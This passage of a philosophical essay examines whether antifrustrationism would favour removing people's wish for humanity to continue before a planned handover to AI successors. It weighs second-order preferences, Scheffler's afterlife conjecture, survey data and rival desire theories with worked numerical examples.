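If somebody drugs a woman so that she stops wanting humanity to continue, this may also go against her wish to keep caring about humanity's future, or her wish that nobody tamper with her mind. These wishes are second-order preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. Wanting to stop wanting cigarettes is another example, whereas wanting a cigarette is a first-order preference.

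A natural objection to the removal argument is that taking away people's wish for humanity to continue frustrates their second-order preference to stay as they are. Antifrustrationists have to count this against removal.

### What the further wish costs

Suppose that each of the hundred people in the worked example also wants nobody to take away their wish for humanity to continue. This further wish is fulfilled, and scores 0, if humanity continues (option A) or if the handover takes place while people still have the original wish (option B). Removing the original wish (option C) frustrates the further one. Assume for now, as the argument requires, that the loss of the original wish counts for nothing.

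| Strength of the further wish | A. Humanity continues | B. Handover, wish intact | C. Removal, then handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −500 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | −500 | −1,000 | −400 |
| 5 | −500 | −1,000 | −500 |
| 6 | −500 | −1,000 | −600 |

If people's wish not to have their wishes changed has strength 4, option C leaves 400 in unmet wishes and is still better than A. At strength 6, the total is 600 and C is worse. The threshold is 5 only because the next generation's unmet wishes in A come to 5 for each person now alive. With two later generations it would be 10, and with three it would be 15, which is more than the strength of the wish for humanity to continue. So over a long future, the objection justifies keeping humanity only if people mind having their wishes changed more than they mind human extinction.

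Some people might also want to lose the wish. Someone who lies awake worrying about humanity's future might be glad to stop caring about it, and leaving her wish in place would frustrate that second-order preference. If twenty of the hundred people want to lose the wish and eighty want to keep it, all with strength 6, then total frustration is 480 under C and 620 under A.

The figures are invented, but there is some reason to think the further wish is common. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) discusses Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last tests she needs or take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. If well-being is just the satisfaction of desires, she should seemingly be indifferent between the two, which is hard to believe. Yu's explanation is that readers reasonably assume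 Faith has other desires that the description leaves out. She probably wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, live a meaningful life, and avoid changing her psychology by artificial means.

People want to keep some of their desires but don't care about keeping others. Yu points out that someone can want potato chips without caring whether she goes on wanting them, whereas a lifelong Red Sox fan would be unhappy to think she would stop caring whether the team wins. The wish for humanity to continue is probably like the fan's for some people, but many others rarely think about it and probably fit neither example. Even they may object to the method. Yu observes that people don't mind coming to like classical music because their friends play it, but would be at least somewhat concerned if a drug had caused the change. How bad it would be to remove the wish therefore depends on the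 method as well as on what the wish means to people.

### A pop star and a honeymoon

Zinke considers this objection in a short paper that is the fullest discussion of satisfying people by changing what they want. The paper appears in *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri 2021), the proceedings of a conference on utilitarianism. Zinke assumes that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises preference satisfaction, so she counts fulfilled preferences as adding value.

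On that assumption, she sees little reason to count satisfaction only when it comes from changing the facts, and even less reason to count it only when it comes from changing preferences. She uses two cases to defend a middle view, which she calls liberal preference utilitarianism, that counts both.

In one case, your teenage daughter Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Zinke thinks you should try to change what she wants, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk. In the other, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains and he wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and are determined to go together, so the only way to satisfy both is to change what at least one of them wants.

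Antifrustrationists can agree about both cases, but on their view a smaller change is enough. If Ann stops wanting to be a pop star, her frustration is gone, and giving her a love of painting adds nothing except through its effects on her other wishes. In the honeymoon case, Ann only needs to lose her wish for the mountains. Other things equal, it would be just as good if she and Ben both lost interest in having a honeymoon at all. Few people would regard that as an equally happy solution, and on Zinke's assumption it isn't one, because no wish for a honeymoon would be fulfilled.

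The cases give only limited support to removing wishes before a handover, because nobody can make Ann a pop star, grant both honeymoon wishes, or give the widower what he wanted.

### Changing the highest preference first

Ann might not want anyone to change her wish to be a pop star. Zinke replies that this is a problem only for someone who changes Ann's preferences in the wrong order. If Ann has a preference B that nobody change her preference A, we should change B before A. If she has a further preference that nobody change B, we should change that one first. If this series of preferences never ends, we should change all the relevant ones at once. Zinke admits that this would be very demanding in practice, but she is asking only what would be good.

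An antifrustrationist can use this reply because it doesn't require fulfilled preferences to add value. Somebody would make the hundred people stop minding the removal of their wish for humanity to continue before removing the wish itself. Option C would then score 0 again, however strongly they had minded.

But changing the highest preference first probably does not avoid frustration. Preference B was that nobody change A, and somebody does change A. The reply works only if B no longer counts once people have lost it, even if they lose it just before A is changed. Step 2 of the removal argument assumes the same about the wish for humanity to continue, so anyone who thinks that lost wishes still count will think that B counts too.

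Even if lost wishes don't count, a difficulty remains. Suppose a robber drugs a bank's night watchman at ten o'clock and opens the vault at eleven. The watchman is unconscious when the vault opens, but he was awake and wanted to prevent the robbery when it began at ten. Similarly, someone who removes people's wish not to have their wishes changed, in order to remove their wish for humanity to continue, begins to interfere with the second wish while the first is still in force.

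Whether this frustrates B depends on exactly what B is a preference for. If Ann wants only to go on wanting to be a pop star, she still wants to be one after the first stage, so B has not yet been frustrated. If she wants nobody to try to change her wish to be a pop star, the first stage frustrates B while she still has B. People who object to brainwashing usually seem to have the second kind of preference, so they wouldn't be reassured that the programme starts by removing their objection.

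Zinke herself notes one exception. Someone might want nobody to interfere with this very preference, or with any of her preferences, including this one. Such a preference protects itself, because changing it violates it. It has no place in the hierarchy, so nobody can avoid the violation by first changing a preference above it. Zinke isn't sure that the idea makes sense, but self-reference of this sort is often harmless. For example, a club can have a rule that members may change its rules, including this one, only by a two-thirds vote. A self-protecting preference can also be ordinary. A person who says that she doesn't want anyone messing with her head presumably includes that preference.

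Even then, Zinke says, the satisfaction of all the person's other preferences might outweigh the violation. An antifrustrationist can't appeal to satisfaction, only to the frustration that the change prevents. If the hundred people's further wish is also a wish against its own removal, and has strength 6, C causes 600 units of frustration whatever the order of the changes, and A is better. At strength 4, C is still better.

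She might reply that the frustration is very brief, since it ends once the drug takes effect. But if its badness depended on how long it lasted, a quick operation on people's minds would be almost harmless and a slow one much worse. People who object to such operations aren't objecting to how long they take.

Once somebody has changed all of a person's higher preferences, she will probably approve of the result. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, gives a reason not to treat her approval as decisive. In the paper's example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 to 1, he rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. If he became the banker, he would rate that life at 1.

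The change raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1 if we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, but this neglects his present interest in keeping his values. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, but this assesses his life as a banker by values he would no longer hold. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure of welfare based on satisfying preferences will have one of these drawbacks or a mixture of both.

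The difficulty arises only when a person's preferences about her preferences change too. Voorhoeve contrasts Paul with a hedonist who switches from liking fish to liking steak. The hedonist's case is easy because she ranks every combination of taste and dinner by pleasure, both before and after the switch. Changing a person's highest preference first therefore makes an easy case hard. She no longer holds the view from which she objected, but there is no more reason to defer to her new view than to her old one. Voorhoeve also assumes that Paul's values change innocently, for instance through contact with friends, and allows that coercion might discredit his later view. Planners who remove people's objections in order to remove their wish can't easily claim that the change was innocent.

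### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke thinks a more serious objection is that her theory recommends changing preferences far too much. One could trivially maximise satisfaction by deleting everyone's unsatisfied preferences and then giving everyone the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, her theory implies that Ann should passionately want it to be even.

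Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine, similar to the desire machine, that changes the preferences of anyone who plugs in. Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that we should all plug in and that each of us has a duty to plug in everyone else. She finds this counterintuitive, but says the rest of her paper will not interest readers who don't mind it.

Only the deleting stage matters to an antifrustrationist, so her machine would be simpler than Zinke's and would leave its users less strange. A father with healthy children would still want them to be healthy, but if his brother had stopped speaking to him, he would no longer mind.

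Zinke's machine beats any ordinary way of satisfying people, because it makes their preferences as strong as possible. The deleting machine only ties with a world in which people get everything they want, but nobody can bring about such a world. So if we set aside people's objections to the machine, a negative preference utilitarian would in practice still have a duty to plug everyone in. The machine would leave the wish for humanity to continue in place for as long as humanity was going to continue, and would delete it if somebody scheduled a handover.

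### Should actual preferences come first?

Zinke still thinks you should steer Ann away from pop music, so she accepts that changing preferences is sometimes right. She concludes that preference utilitarians need an additional principle for deciding when to change the facts and when to change the preferences. As an illustration, she offers the Preference Principle, under which we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if they are impossible to satisfy, for example because they are very unrealistic or contradict one another.

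This gives the intuitive answer in all her cases. It also implies that we should grant the wish for humanity to continue instead of removing it, so long as granting it is possible and no other actual wish conflicts with it. If one of the hundred people wanted AI systems to succeed humanity, there would be a conflict like the one between Ann and Ben, and the principle doesn't specify whose preference should give way. Second-order preferences could help decide. If each person minds having their wish changed with strength 6, changing the one dissenter's wish overrides second-order preferences with a total strength of 6, while changing the other ninety-nine people's wishes overrides a total of 594.

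However, Zinke doubts whether a preference utilitarian can justify the principle. The obvious reasons for it are that people should determine their own preferences, or that changing their preferences threatens their autonomy or identity. But preference utilitarianism has no natural place for these values, because it treats satisfied preferences as the only moral good.

Her doubt applies equally to antifrustrationism, which gives no reason to try fulfilling wishes first. The closest justification is that people generally want others to fulfil their wishes, not change them. That would explain why actual preferences usually come first, without adding autonomy as a separate value. However, the priority would then be only as strong as those second-order preferences, and it would disappear if planners could avoid frustrating them by changing them first. An antifrustrationist who relies on Zinke's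 reply to defend removal therefore gives up her best reason for putting actual preferences first.

### Can new satisfactions make up for the change?

St. Jules argues that antifrustrationism protects people in a way that views giving positive value to fulfilled wishes don't. On those views, it can be better to leave an existing wish partly unfulfilled and to create and fulfil a new one, even against the person's will, if the new wish is strong enough. Under antifrustrationism, new fulfilled wishes add no value, so they can never make up for violating someone's wish not to be manipulated.

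Yu considers a pill that also gives Faith a "counter-desire", which is satisfied only if she takes the pill. For example, she now wants to keep her ambition to be an astronaut, and the pill would make her want to have got rid of it. Yu assigns a strength of 5 to her desire to be an astronaut and 3 to her desire to keep that ambition.

| Faith's choice | Total preference view | Antifrustrationism |
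| --- | --- | --- |
| Become an astronaut | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 |
| Take the pill, no counter-desire | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |
| Take the pill, counter-desire of strength 3 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | −3 |
| Take the pill, counter-desire of strength 6 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 | −3 |
| Take the pill, counter-desire of strength 10 | 5 − 3 + 10 = 12 | −3 |

With a counter-desire of strength 6, the total view ranks the options equally, which Yu accepts as a slightly unwelcome result. At strength 10, it favours the pill. On antifrustrationism, the pill is worse than becoming an astronaut however much Faith would enjoy having wanted it. The same goes for substitution in option D, where planners can't make up for overriding people's wish to stay as they are by giving them an intense wish for AI systems to succeed humanity.

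This is an advantage, but antifrustrationism also gives a smaller penalty for overriding people. On the total view, respecting Faith's wish to keep her ambition adds 3 and overriding it subtracts 3, a difference of 6. On antifrustrationism, the difference is only 3.

St. Jules returns to the problem in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, using a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man devoted to his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that makes him abandon them all and read about science, with greater satisfaction over his lifetime. Hidden desires aren't enough to explain why the pill would be bad for him, because we can stipulate that his gains exceed those losses too. St. Jules thinks a principled explanation must count some of the man's original attitudes as less satisfied or more frustrated, and must not allow his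 new attitudes to make up fully for this.

Antifrustrationism does the second of these completely. If lost wishes count for nothing, it does the first only in part, because his wish not to change still counts but his love of philosophy does not.

Antifrustrationism also allows the removal of one frustration to compensate for another, without any new satisfaction. Suppose the man has always wanted, with strength 3, to win a race that he will never win, and wants, with strength 2, not to take the pill. Forcing him to take it adds a frustration of 2 and removes one of 3, so antifrustrationism implies that forcing him is better, other things equal.

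Other people's frustration can outweigh his objection in the same way. When the hundred people's further wish has strength 4, option C creates 400 units of frustration by going against that wish, but prevents 500 in the next generation. St. Jules defends similar trade-offs within one life by saying that they don't override the original interest. This defence doesn't work for option C, because somebody changes the hundred people against their wishes.

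## What else depends on the wish for humanity to continue?

Option C scores well only if somebody can remove people's wish for humanity to continue without harming their other wishes. But a grandmother in Wales may also want people to keep speaking Welsh and her young grandson to have children, and a handover would frustrate both wishes.

### Doomsday and infertility

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that much of what people value now depends on their confidence that others will live after them. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal life span, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks that most would be dismayed, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, and that many would find their work less worth doing.

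Some of the dismay would be about loved ones who die in the collision. To set this aside, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the generation now alive. This is close to the handover, except that no AI systems take over. James describes boredom, depression and rising suicide. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

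Pursuits whose success depends on later people are most at risk. Cancer research may take generations to produce a cure, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. People who write for future readers or keep up a tradition are in a similar position. Scheffler is less sure about music, good food and sex, which James's characters also stop enjoying. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would still matter a good deal.

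In Scheffler's account, people lose interest in their work because they no longer expect humanity to have a future, though they still want it to have one. Announcing a handover would therefore tend to make people give up many of their projects but keep the wish for humanity to continue, which is the opposite of what removal does.

An antifrustrationist who uses the endpoint count, which ignores wishes that people lose before those wishes fail, would have to see something good in this apathy. If a researcher stops wanting to cure cancer when she hears the news, the lack of a cure can't frustrate her. The apathy counts as bad only if it frustrates other wishes, though it often would. The narrator of James's novel, for example, keeps trying to enjoy books, food and wine, and rarely succeeds.

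Scheffler also imagines an all-powerful being who can make things matter to people again, either by giving humanity a future or by giving people a drug that makes them falsely believe it has one. He expects people wouldn't regard the two options as equally good. Antifrustrationists can agree, because whether a wish is fulfilled depends on the facts. But their view implies that the drug could be worse than leaving people apathetic, since it would revive many wishes that are bound to be frustrated.

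### Would people really lose interest?

Scheffler finds his conjecture plausible, draws on a novel, and then stipulates that it is true without testing it. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, replies that both scenarios might leave plenty of value and meaning in people's lives. A nurse who eases a patient's pain tonight, for example, has done what she set out to do, whether or not anyone is alive in a century. People who lose some projects might also find enough in others to make up for the loss.

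A critic can also ask why the date of humanity's end should matter so much. Scheffler recalls the nine-year-old in *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years off. Scheffler accepts that people need humanity to have a long future but not an endless one. But he isn't sure they have a reason for this distinction, and suspects that they don't know how to think about such long periods. In that case, the despair in the infertile world may be a mood people could get over. They might also despair less if they had known since childhood that they would be the last generation. Scheffler thinks they would more likely lack confidence from the start, but neither side has much evidence.

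Another reason to expect less apathy in option C is that the hundred people there have lost the wish for humanity to continue. People in James's novel still have that wish, and grief that humanity is ending may be why they can't enjoy their dinners. The hundred might not feel this grief, so they might go on enjoying food and one another's company. But losing the wish wouldn't help the cancer researcher, whose goal requires patients, or the Welsh teacher, whose goal requires speakers. Scheffler finds it implausible that projects like these would be just as valuable if humanity were about to disappear, and a critic who thinks nursing or dinner would still have a point could agree.

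### Removing one wish or removing them all

Suppose that each of the hundred people also has connected wishes that come true if humanity continues and fail after a handover. If somebody removes only the wish for humanity to continue, the connected wishes count against C, just as people's wish not to have their wishes changed does. C then falls behind A once the connected wishes' total strength exceeds 5 per person. The two kinds of wish add up, so someone who minds the change with strength 3 and has connected wishes of strength 3 adds 6 to the total against C.

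Connected wishes count against C only to the extent that A would have fulfilled them. Suppose the teacher has a wish of strength 4 that Welsh survive, and Welsh has an even chance of surviving if humanity continues. Her expected frustration is then 2 in A and 4 in C, so the handover increases it by 2.

How much a handover frustrates people's wishes also depends on exactly what they want. If a handover left no humans alive, it would fulfill a doctor's wish that nobody die of cancer. But most doctors would presumably say they want people to live without cancer, and the handover would frustrate that wish.

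Planners could try to remove the connected wishes as well. Scheffler thinks there is almost a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. If he is right, planners can't easily stop the teacher from wanting Welsh to survive while she still loves it, so they would have to make her stop loving it. If they did the same with her old school, her choir and her hopes for her grandson, she would have little left to care about beyond her own comfort and her friends. Even the friendships might suffer because, as Scheffler notes, friends normally have outside interests that help keep the friendship going.

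On the endpoint count, none of this is a loss in itself. On the yearly count, connected wishes of strength 4 raise the loss for each year before the removal from 25 to 35, so planners would have to complete the removal within about 14 years, instead of 20, for C to beat A. On the permanent count, removing the connected wishes doesn't reduce the loss, because their failure counts in full anyway.

### How many people want humanity to continue?

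Most people say that human extinction would be bad. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 people in the United States and 143 in China about extinction within the next hundred years. In the US sample, 68.6% called it bad, 6.5% good and 24.9% neither. The Chinese figures were 69.9%, 9.1% and 21.0%.

If the hundred people were like the American sample, and only the 69 who called extinction bad wanted humanity to continue, the loss under option B would be 690 instead of 1,000. B would still be worse than A, and planners would have to change at least twenty people's minds to put C ahead.

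Most participants were picturing a catastrophe that killed everyone with great suffering, which is very different from a handover. On average, they considered extinction bad even if it was painless, and worse if it was painful. Two of the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the pain of the people dying, which a handover avoids, and the loss of all human progress, which a handover might also avoid if the AI systems preserved that progress.

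*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), an earlier study that comes closer to the handover, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. It then asked those people whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater or smaller than the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who says the first difference is smaller regards extinction as uniquely bad, since the last 20% of deaths matter more to her than the first 80%.

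Other participants answered the same questions about different versions of the scenario, including one in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The table gives the share who regarded extinction as uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
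| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version doubled the share in Britain, but the increase in the US was not quite statistically significant. In both countries, more than four-fifths of the people who read this version ranked universal infertility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. So most people think it would be bad for humanity to end this way even if nobody is killed. But some respondents may have been thinking of couples who want a baby, and the question didn't mention successors.

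The description of the future made the largest difference. Many people may want humanity to continue mainly because they expect later generations to live well. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Planners might therefore weaken the wish by making people gloomier about the future, without mentioning AI.

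These answers are much weaker evidence of how strong the wish is. When Coleman and colleagues asked their American participants about extinction on its own, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who care more about preventing extinction might still put healthcare first because they think extinction is unlikely, so a low rank doesn't show that the wish is weak. A rating of 6 out of 7 for badness doesn't show that the wish is strong either, because it doesn't compare the wish with others, such as someone's wish to own a house.

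Asking people to make a choice that Scheffler credits to the philosopher Niko Kolodny would be more informative. They could die sooner and have humanity survive long after them, or live to old age and have humanity perish when they do. The number of years someone would give up shows how much she wants humanity to continue compared with how much she wants to live. A quick answer may still differ from her preference in Fehige's sense, which depends on the attitude she would take with the matter fully in mind. The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so people who answer without such a reminder may want humanity to continue more than they realise.

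No published survey appears to ask the general public whether they would accept AI systems as humanity's successors. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* comes fairly close. Two-thirds of the American adults surveyed thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. But someone who fears that kind of harm could either accept or reject a peaceful handover. Some people do want a handover. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", though it gives no indication of how common the attitude is.

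### People whom the removal misses

No method of changing people's wishes is likely to work on everyone. As each person missed costs 10, C beats A only while fewer than fifty of the hundred keep the wish. If people also have connected wishes that nobody has removed, the margin is smaller:

| Strength of connected wishes, per person | C beats A if the number who keep the main wish is |
| --- | --- |
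| 0 | below 50 |
| 1 | below 40 |
| 3 | below 20 |
| 5 | never low enough (C ties with A at zero) |

In the table, everyone's wish is equally strong. In practice, the people who care most about humanity's future would probably be the hardest to change. Suppose thirty people each hold the wish with strength 20, and the other seventy hold weaker wishes that add up to 400, so the total is still 1,000. If the removal works on all seventy but none of the thirty, it leaves 600 in frustration, and C is worse than A even though most people no longer mind.

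People who want AI systems to succeed humanity have the opposite effect. If five of the hundred want this with strength 10, A frustrates their wish and falls to −550. C then beats A if fewer than 55 of the other 95 keep their wish for humanity to continue.

### Could humanity end without loss?

In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the end of humanity need not be a catastrophe. Humanity can't last forever, since the stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction now is extinction later. He also sees no value in a long history for its own sake. If a crowded population died out early, a sparse one lasted much longer, and each life in one had an equally good counterpart in the other, he would have no reason to prefer the longer history.

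Handfield doesn't claim that the end would involve no loss. He divides the well-being of a generation i into private goods p, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods s, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. If there are n generations in all, then

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

The last generations lose most of their shared goods, and Handfield considers this the most powerful reason to prolong the species. But it is not an impartial reason, because it comes from those generations' attachment to their own projects. If they have children to keep the projects going, some later generation suffers the loss instead.

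This affects the comparison between A and B. The example has assumed that if humanity continues, everyone's wish for it to continue comes true, but some generation will be the last. If the next generation is the last, and its hundred members also want humanity to continue with strength 10, A comes to −1,500, with −500 from their ordinary unmet wishes and −1,000 from their unmet wish for humanity to continue. That is worse than B, so C beats A even if the removal works on nobody. A defender of A might hope that the last generation will live in such bad conditions that it won't want humanity to continue. Handfield is less hopeful, because he thinks people's attachment to their projects may keep them from seeing that it is time to stop.

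Fehige's antifrustrationism would make Handfield's conclusion easier to reach, but Handfield sets it aside, along with other views that count a typical extra life as making things worse. He thinks these views deserve more credence than they usually get, but he wants his argument to work even on assumptions that favour a long future for humanity.

On Handfield's account, people might lose very little in a handover. He thinks shared goods depend on cultural continuity, so those who carry on a generation's projects needn't belong to the same species. Similar achievements by unrelated aliens wouldn't be enough, but AI systems that learned Welsh from Welsh speakers and went on writing poems in it might be continuous in the right way. Suppose each of the hundred people has connected wishes with a total strength of 6. If the AI systems fulfil two-thirds of these by strength, C scores −200, which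 is better than A's original −500. If they fulfil none, C scores −600, which is worse.

Scheffler is more doubtful. He allows that a new kind of person might be some consolation if humans disappeared, depending on what these people were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that this would seem as good as humanity continuing.

What counts as humanity's survival is open to question. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, originally copied from human brains and with a psychology much like ours. Many people would not regard this as human extinction in the usual sense. Someone who wants minds and a culture like ours to go on might get what she wants from a handover to such successors, in which case nobody would need to remove her wish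 first.

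## Do other theories of preference avoid the result?

In 1982 the political philosopher John Rawls complained that people who base all value on desire have to be "bare persons", ready to take up any new aim and drop any loyalty if that would bring them more satisfaction overall. Such a person would give up the wish for humanity to continue as soon as they found a wish that was easier to satisfy.

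Brian Barry replied to Rawls in 1989, in a short paper that Dietz takes as his starting point. Rawls had assumed that if satisfying desires is good, it must be good for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry granted that Rawls's charge would be correct on that assumption, but thought it more plausible that it is good for people to get the things they actually want. On this view, satisfying desires is good but creating satisfied ones is neutral, so people have no reason to swap their aims for easier ones.

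Rawls's charge, as he worded it, doesn't apply to antifrustrationists, who aren't tempted by the promise of extra satisfaction. They are ready to drop attachments because attachments can end in disappointment, and they don't need new ones in exchange. On their view, if a man's football club is about to go bankrupt, then other things equal it would be as good for him to stop caring about the club as for someone to rescue it. Barry's idea seems to explain what is wrong with this view, since the man wants the club to survive. But it is surprisingly hard to turn the idea into a theory that also explains what is wrong with option C, in which, before a handover, somebody removes people's wish for humanity to continue.

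### Arneson's pill

Most of the recent discussion concerns replacing wishes, not just removing them. In Arneson's original case, a man is devoted to his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking, and a pill would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, replaces these new interests with reading about science. He also stipulates that the man would have had a happy and fulfilling life without the pill, and that after taking it he has no false beliefs about his relationships or his reading. If his family would miss him, they could take similar pills, which makes the case a small version of option D, in which planners replace the hundred people's wish with one for AI systems to succeed humanity.

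St. Jules denies that the pill would be good for a man who prefers not to take it. He accepts that people can be wrong about what is good for them, as when a boy refuses to go to the dentist and ignores how he will feel when his teeth hurt. But the boy will have those feelings whatever he thinks now, whereas the man will have a passion for science only if he takes the pill. If he refuses, he never has the wishes that the pill would have satisfied, so he hasn't neglected any of his own wishes. If somebody forces him to take it, they treat him in a way he objects to, at least at the time.

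Part of this argument applies to option C. The hundred people would have grounds for complaint during the removal of their wish, though not afterwards, whereas they would never have grounds for complaint about this wish if humanity continued and nobody interfered with them. However, the pill replaces many wishes with new ones, and St. Jules mainly concludes that the new wishes shouldn't make up for the loss of the old. Option C supplies no new wish, so anyone objecting to it on the same grounds has to show that losing a wish is a loss in itself.

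### The four options on the total preference view

On the total preference view, fulfilled wishes add value, so we also need a figure for the next generation's fulfilled wishes, which we didn't need under antifrustrationism. Suppose the strengths of these fulfilled wishes add up to 2,000, alongside the 500 in unmet wishes. As in the original example, lost wishes score 0, the new wish in D has strength 10, and we leave out the AI systems' own wishes.

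| Option | The hundred people | The next generation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Humanity continues | +1,000 | +2,000 − 500 | +2,500 |
| B. Handover, wish intact | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| C. Removal, then handover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Substitution, then handover | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |

The total view gives the verdict on C that most people would want. It counts fulfilling the hundred people's wish as 1,000 better than removing it, and it would rank A above C even if the next generation had no fulfilled wishes.

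D is as good as A for the hundred people, and A is ahead only because of the next generation. If the next generation's fulfilled wishes came to 400 instead of 2,000, A would score +900 and D would win. Planners can also make the new wish stronger. D ties with A at strength 25 for each person and leads by 500 at strength 30. On the permanent count, which counts lost wishes as failed, D's score falls by 1,000, but planners can make up for this with a new wish of strength 40. Rawls's charge therefore applies fully to the total view.

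The successors cause a larger problem. If they have preferences, any that are fulfilled add to the scores of B, C and D. D beats A once these add more than 1,500, C does so above 2,500, and B does so above 3,500, even though all hundred people in B still object to the handover. More human generations would raise A's score too, by 1,500 each if they are like the next one, so the comparison depends on which population would have more fulfilment. St. Jules thinks it quite likely that future technology will make it possible to reprogram the attitudes of artificially conscious beings. Someone could then give the successors very strong wishes for things they already have, and on the total view every such wish would count in favour of replacing us.

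Some total theorists would object to the +1,000 in the first row. Yu lists the desire that people living centuries from now flourish among those that philosophers suspect are too remote from a person's life to affect her well-being. One proposed remedy is that a desire affects someone's well-being only if she believes it is satisfied or frustrated. In one version, a frustrated desire harms her only if she believes it is frustrated.

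This proposal doesn't help with the handover, because planners could avoid what is bad about B by convincing people that humanity would continue. They could grant the wish, remove it or lie about it. Yu rejects the proposal for a different reason, using the example of two businessmen who want their families to love them but have no belief about whether they do. The one whose family loves him seems better off, but the proposal implies that both men are equally well off.

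### Dietz's search for a theory

Dietz calls a desire theory of well-being "proactive" if it implies that people benefit from acquiring new desires that are satisfied, and "reactive" if it implies that they don't. The total view is proactive, and Barry's view is reactive. Dietz thinks that even someone who holds a reactive theory must accept the two principles behind his hypnosis cases. The first is that people benefit from getting what they have come to want. The second is that a bystander who knows what people will want can benefit them by arranging it in advance.

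Both principles seem right in the case of option D. Suppose an engineer learns that planners will give people a wish for AI systems to succeed humanity. She can't stop them, but she can fix a fault that would make the systems fail after a few years. It would be strange to deny that fixing it helps people get what they will want. A reactive theory has to imply that the repair helps in this way, but that the planners did people no favour by giving them the wish.

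Antifrustrationism manages this, because it counts leaving the new wish unfulfilled as bad, and the engineer helps to fulfil it. But Dietz thinks that it abandons the original reason for being reactive, which was Barry's idea that well-being depends on getting the particular things one wants. Antifrustrationism treats frustration as bad in itself, as some hedonists treat pain, while the total view treats satisfaction as a good to acquire. Both theories make well-being depend on being in the right state, whether or not the person cares about being in it.

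A mathematician who has spent years trying to prove a conjecture illustrates the difference. She knows she may fail, but she would rather go on wanting the proof than stop caring. Under antifrustrationism, if she is going to fail, losing interest would be better for her, other things equal. An antifrustrationist can reply that the theory does respond to what she wants, since failure is bad only because she wants the proof. That explains why failing is worse for her than succeeding, but not why losing interest would be as good as succeeding, because she wants a proof, not freedom from wanting one. Dietz's diagnosis therefore seems correct, and it identifies what is odd about step 5 of the removal argument. If the aim is to avoid frustration, it makes no difference in itself whether humanity continues or people stop wanting it to.

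Dietz considers several ways of being reactive without being antifrustrationist. One of them, actualism, judges every possible outcome by the desires people actually have. If the hundred people keep their wish and humanity continues, actualism implies that D would have been worse for them, because it would have frustrated their actual wish. But suppose the planners choose D, and lost wishes don't count. The only relevant wish the hundred people then actually have is for AI systems to succeed humanity. A would have frustrated that wish, which counts as −1,000, whereas D fulfils it. So whichever option the planners choose, actualism will then imply that it was 2,000 better for the hundred people than the other.

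Dietz takes another objection to actualism from Eden Lin. Actualism can imply that someone would have been well off in a life where all her desires were frustrated, as long as that life contained the things she wants in her actual life.

### Planners who control the wish

Dietz thinks one of his own theories, choice-relative desire satisfactionism, comes closest to Barry's idea. On this theory, how well off someone is depends on who is judging and when. A judge can count the satisfaction of a desire as a benefit only if whether the desire exists doesn't depend on what that judge does at that time. So the hypnotist can't count the satisfaction of the wish he is about to create, but a bystander can, and so can the hypnotist once the woman has the wish.

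Dietz designed the theory for cases where desires are created. In option C the wish already exists, but the planners decide how long it lasts, so we need to know what "existence" means in the theory.

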